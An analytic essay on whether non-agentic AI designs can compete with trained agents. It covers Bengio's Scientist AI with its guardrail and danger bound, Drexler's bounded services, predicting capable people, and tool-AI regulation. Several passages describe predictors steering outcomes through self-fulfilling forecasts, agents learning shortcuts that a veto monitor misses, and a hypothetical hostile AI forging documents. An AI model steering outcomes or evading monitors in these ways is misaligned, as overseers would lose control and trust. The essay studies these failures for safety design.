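Developers who worry that a network might have hidden aims could train it only to predict, and write whatever agency they need as ordinary code around it. The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues is a detailed design of this kind. To compete, it would have to do the work of trained agents about as well and at a similar price. Bengio and colleagues give mathematical and informal arguments for the design but report no trained system, so any judgement of whether it could compete has to rest on experiments with other systems.

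### Facts and claims

If people claim on a thousand web pages that a remedy works, an ordinary language model learns to write that it works. The builders of a Scientist AI would first rewrite every source as statements that are true or false, and mark each statement as a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records who said what, where and when.

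For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The training data would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Likewise, for a story in which a robot begs to stay switched on, the data would record that somebody wrote such a story. The hope is that the network will treat the robot's plea as evidence about the author, without acquiring a drive to stay switched on.

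The network, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, also has to estimate whether each claim is true, although the data rarely establish this with certainty. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a clinic would announce success 60% of the time if it worked and 30% of the time if it didn't. After one announcement, the probability that the drug works is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. Independent announcements from three clinics raise it to 89%. If two of the clinics were only repeating the first, it stays at 67%.

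This is Bayesian updating, and the Predictor's training target is the result of doing it with all the data at once:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that statement y is true given context x, D is the dataset, and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities held before seeing any data. The prior is meant to be broad and to favour simple causal explanations. Nobody can calculate the right-hand side exactly, so the network approximates it. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates unstated facts that might be relevant to a question, and the system averages the Predictor's estimates over them.

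Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide a program that does it. This is a large gap because the program would have to process the whole training corpus.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Consequence-invariant training* means that the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which predictor the developer gets. The developer may train the Predictor to forecast what would happen if a newspaper printed its forecast, but may not reward it for what then happens. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as releasing five versions of a forecasting system and keeping the one with the best track record. The results of published forecasts can still enter the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records.

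Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry to make the idea precise. Suppose a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn, and any published forecast that gives a move to the right a probability between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the marker towards +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the steering.

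But left and right are interchangeable in this game, so a predictor with no stake in the outcome should behave symmetrically around zero and forecast 50% at zero itself. The steering predictor forecasts 75% there. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that steered the marker towards zero would still pass this test, because its behaviour is also symmetric.

They require the training process to treat mirror-image predictors alike, but don't require a half-trained Predictor to have this symmetry, because ordinary errors would break it. They concede that the training requirement is hard to verify by watching a system's behaviour.

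### One query, step by step

*AI Safety* (2026) mentions an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's booking system, and the designers have described the harm to avoid in ordinary words, as an outage of more than an hour (these details are invented).

1. The scaffold collects the evidence. The vendor's assurance that the patch is safe goes in as a communication act, and the results of the hospital's own tests go in as factual observations.
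2. The scaffold asks the Predictor how likely an outage is if the hospital installs the patch, and how likely it is otherwise.
3. The Explainer suggests a hidden fact that would matter: the patch may change the format of patient records. The Predictor thinks this 30% likely. It puts the chance of an outage at 20% if the format changes and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7%. Without the patch it is 1%.
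4. The guardrail, a rule in the scaffold's code, compares the two on a scale of log-odds: ln(0.067/0.933) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 2.0. The patch multiplies the odds of an outage by about seven. If the designers set the threshold at 0.7, which allows roughly a doubling, the guardrail blocks the patch.
5. The scaffold falls back on something safer, such as trying the patch on a copy of the system. If the format turns out not to change, that result becomes a new observation, the estimate falls to 1%, and the hospital can install the patch.

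The guardrail also applies to answers. If releasing a forecast would make harm too likely, the system returns no prediction. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, as with the bank run, the scaffold chooses among them using a written rule that people can audit.

This assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. But refusing the patch could also be dangerous if it closes a security hole. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis, and I suspect a hospital has many of them.

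### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even with this kind of training, chance could produce a Predictor that calls harmful actions safe. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

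To define R, the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the weights are still random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that a finite C exists. The substantive argument is about why C and R should be small.

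C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, and R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could do severe damage only by misjudging 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

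Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative. Their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the number depends almost entirely on that assumption. If a single flaw, such as a blind spot for slow manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous Predictors would be the share with that flaw, which might be 1%. They also acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

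The safety case also depends on the guardrail being adequate when the probabilities behind it are exactly right. It may not be, because small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold even though no single answer reached the threshold.

The bound covers only harm that comes from the Predictor's own hidden aims. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Even a perfectly honest Predictor may miss a hazard that nobody has recorded. Bengio and colleagues also leave out deliberately skewed data, hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The last of these matters most commercially, because customers want agents.

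### Who does the acting?

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system that only predicts would lose to one that runs experiments, looks things up, asks questions and adapts to the answers.

They reply that the system can do all this without the Predictor. Audited code or a person can decide to search a database or run a simulation. The results then go through the same rewriting as the training data and reach the Predictor as context. If a trained component chooses the searches, its developers should reward it for making the Predictor more accurate, not for what happens in the world afterwards.

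This is a good answer to the claim that predictors can't use tools. The tests on Humanity's Last Exam suggested that much of the benefit of acting comes from searching and calculating, and code can arrange both. The answer is weaker for a job like running a company's invoicing, where the skill is knowing what to do next. Programmers would have to write that skill down or get it from the Predictor by asking which of several actions is most likely to work.

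Bengio and colleagues caution that the safety argument no longer applies if a developer trains the Predictor on its own interactions and their results, because the training then again favours predictions for their effects. Developers now get their best agents through this kind of training.

### What does forgoing practice cost?

Several of the experiments described so far give a rough idea of this, though none measures it directly. Practice added more than 50 points to R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition, 14 points to the larger Xiaomi model's score on long programming tasks, and about 8 points to the newer *Orchard* model's score on bug repairs.

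These gains could understate how much a developer would lose by giving up practice. The Xiaomi and *Orchard* models had already learned a lot from recordings of other agents, and many of those agents had probably practised. A Scientist AI could learn from such recordings too, since its dataset may include records of past tool use. But if every developer gave up practice, nobody would produce recordings of better agents.

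A company that used a Predictor could also lose less than the full gains from training an agent, because a scaffold can replace some practice with search. Suppose a model writes eight possible repairs, each with an independent 20% chance of being right. At least one is right 83% of the time, so a Predictor that could always recognise a correct repair would raise the success rate from 20% to 83%. The company would pay for eight attempts each time, whereas a practised agent might need one.

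Search also creates a safety risk. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss a planner that uses a predictor to forecast what cameras will show, and always picks the action predicted to make the most people happy. It could easily pick an action after which people only look happy on camera. The Scientist AI is meant to estimate facts rather than camera images, which helps. But a scaffold that searches thousands of plans for the highest estimate will still tend to find plans that the Predictor overrates.

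A developer might also have to spend more at the start, because Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch. The developer couldn't reuse its existing language model, which is its most expensive asset. They argue that the rewritten data lose no information, and that a good enough Predictor could in principle reproduce an ordinary model's next-token probabilities. They haven't tested whether the Predictor would learn as much as an ordinary model for the same money.

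For a fair test, researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same sources and with the same budget. One would get the Scientist AI's training and the best scaffold anyone could write, and the other would get reinforcement learning. The researchers could then compare the cost of each completed task. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective to see whether it becomes safer or reasons better.

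The design looks more competitive as a supervisor. The scaffold can take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the Predictor only to veto them, much as in the hospital example. The customer keeps nearly all of the agent's ability, but the system needs extra computation and wrongly blocks some good actions. *AI Safety* recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls. However, a developer might train the agent with the Predictor's veto switched on. Reinforcement learning would then favour harmful shortcuts that the Predictor fails to recognise, as it favours cheating that graders miss.

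### Many bounded services

Drexler would also avoid putting everything into one agent, but he would do this by dividing the work among AI services rather than restricting how each part learns. LessWrong defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service returns a translation and stops. Some services can be agents, but EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's view that agents are "a class of service-providing products" and are not necessary to drive progress.

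The web store that has to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 could divide the work among several services. One could study the market and return a report, another could design products, and others could find suppliers, write advertisements and keep the accounts. Each would have its own budget and deadline. The owner would read the report, choose a product and pass the choice on to the other services. No service would need knowledge of the whole business, and the owner could replace any of them without changing the rest.

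The owner would also be the slowest step. The obvious improvement is to add a service that reads the reports and chooses which service to call next. The services together could then be an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense, like his automated chief executive, even if none of them plans by itself. He accepts that specialised systems may each need less planning, but says this leaves open how much planning they might do together.

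Limiting each part of the system doesn't guarantee a limit on the whole either. If a program can renew a one-day advertising job every morning, the store has an advertising agent with no end date. To keep the benefit of the architecture, somebody has to limit the combined system too, for instance by requiring a person's approval before it spends more than the original $100,000.

Even when the services in Drexler's approach together form an agent, they still have an advantage over a single trained agent, because people can inspect the reports and orders that pass between services and interrupt the work at those points. Whether dividing the work this way reduces performance depends on the task. The steps in a new business are harder to predict than those in the bug repairs that suited the *Agentless* pipeline, so a fixed division of labour would probably suit it less well.

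### Predicting people who do good work

Hubinger and colleagues propose getting advanced work from a predictor by having it predict what capable people would do. They treat a prompt as an observation and the model's output as a prediction of what else one would observe if the prompt were real. For example, one could give the model a prompt about a researcher starting a project and have it predict a document from a year later. To predict the document well, the model would also have to predict what the researcher did during that year.

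The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is how most articles with that title would begin. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least claimed to present a solution. The example shows how a prompt can change whose work a model predicts, although neither text solved the problem and GPT-3.5 had been through more than pretraining.

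The method becomes dangerous when a request is too ambitious. Suppose the model thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a hostile superhuman AI already exists and would forge whatever document the prompt describes. If people had a one-in-10,000 chance of writing the document, the forger is the author with a probability of about 1%. If people had only a one-in-10-million chance, the forger is the author with a probability of about 91%, and the model will probably predict what a hostile AI would write. (The numbers are invented, but the argument is theirs.)

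Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the approach to stop working above the "max human" level, which they define as what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. AlphaGo passed that level through self-play, which it could not have done by predicting even the best human player. Below that level, the researchers are optimistic that predictors can match agents, even at long-term planning, because people plan and a model can predict their plans.

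Hubinger and colleagues identify one serious problem below the limit. Models do better when they reason in writing, and a model that predicts a person will organise its reasoning as a person would. But a model's strengths differ from a person's. It can read a 500-page manual in seconds and may then get a long sum wrong, so it should reread freely and use a calculator for the sum, while a person would do the opposite. Developers could ask the model to predict a person who was planning the work for an AI. This wouldn't make the model more likely to predict that the planner is an AI, but it would imply that AIs exist in the planner's world. Hubinger and colleagues think that could be a similar problem, though perhaps a smaller one.

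In 2023 this was a concern about the future. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to let models work out for themselves how to reason in writing, and R1-Zero's results suggest that this helps a lot. Hubinger and colleagues also argued, much as Barak does, that most of a model's ability came from pretraining and that further training mainly directed it, but this now looks less certain. Their approach may therefore fall behind agents well before it reaches the limit of what people could do.

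### Laws that favour tools

If predictors and tools can't compete, governments could regulate the market in their favor. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, want governments to prevent companies from building AGI and to encourage what they call tool AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre objects to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He counts a system with only one or two of these properties as a tool, so a self-driving car could qualify. His definition is much looser than Karnofsky's, under which a person makes every decision.

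Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run a model. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for other systems. A limit on computation would restrict a large Scientist AI as much as a large agent. Liability can target agency, and it makes developers pay for damage that outsiders would otherwise bear.

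A firm will change its behaviour only if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by defecting. In the earlier example of two trading firms, each gained $30 per trade by dismissing its overseer, whatever the other did. If regulators caught one violation in five, the penalty would have to exceed $150 per illegal trade. Courts also can't collect more than a firm owns, so unless the law required insurance or a licence, a small company might risk a disaster it could never pay for.

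Violations would be hard to catch because it is easy to turn a predictor into an agent. Anyone with a strong predictor's weights could write a loop and fine-tune the model on a few hundred recordings, an amount that already helped a lot in *Orchard*. Enforcing a law that permitted powerful predictors but banned powerful agents would therefore require controlling access to the weights or monitoring their use.

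States are harder to restrain than firms because no court can fine them. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark argues that self-interest may be enough to restrain them. If nobody knows how to control AGI, a government that builds it endangers itself, so it should forbid AGI at home whatever its rivals do.

Whether this works depends on how likely governments think a loss of control is. Suppose a state values being first at 100, being beaten at −100 and losing control at −1,000, and ignores the risk from its rival's system. If q is the chance of losing control, building is worth 100 − 1,100q. If q is below about 9%, the state will build even if it has no rival. If q is above about 18%, it will not build even if its rival does. Between these values, it will hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

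Tegmark's argument applies above 18%. Between 9% and 18%, a treaty could succeed if each side could check the other, for example by inspecting data centres, although the same chips can run a predictor or an agent. Below 9%, a state would sign only if it would lose more trade or access to chips by breaking the treaty than it expected to gain. RAND's estimates of the growth lost by relying on tools suggest this gain could look very large to a government that thinks it can keep control.
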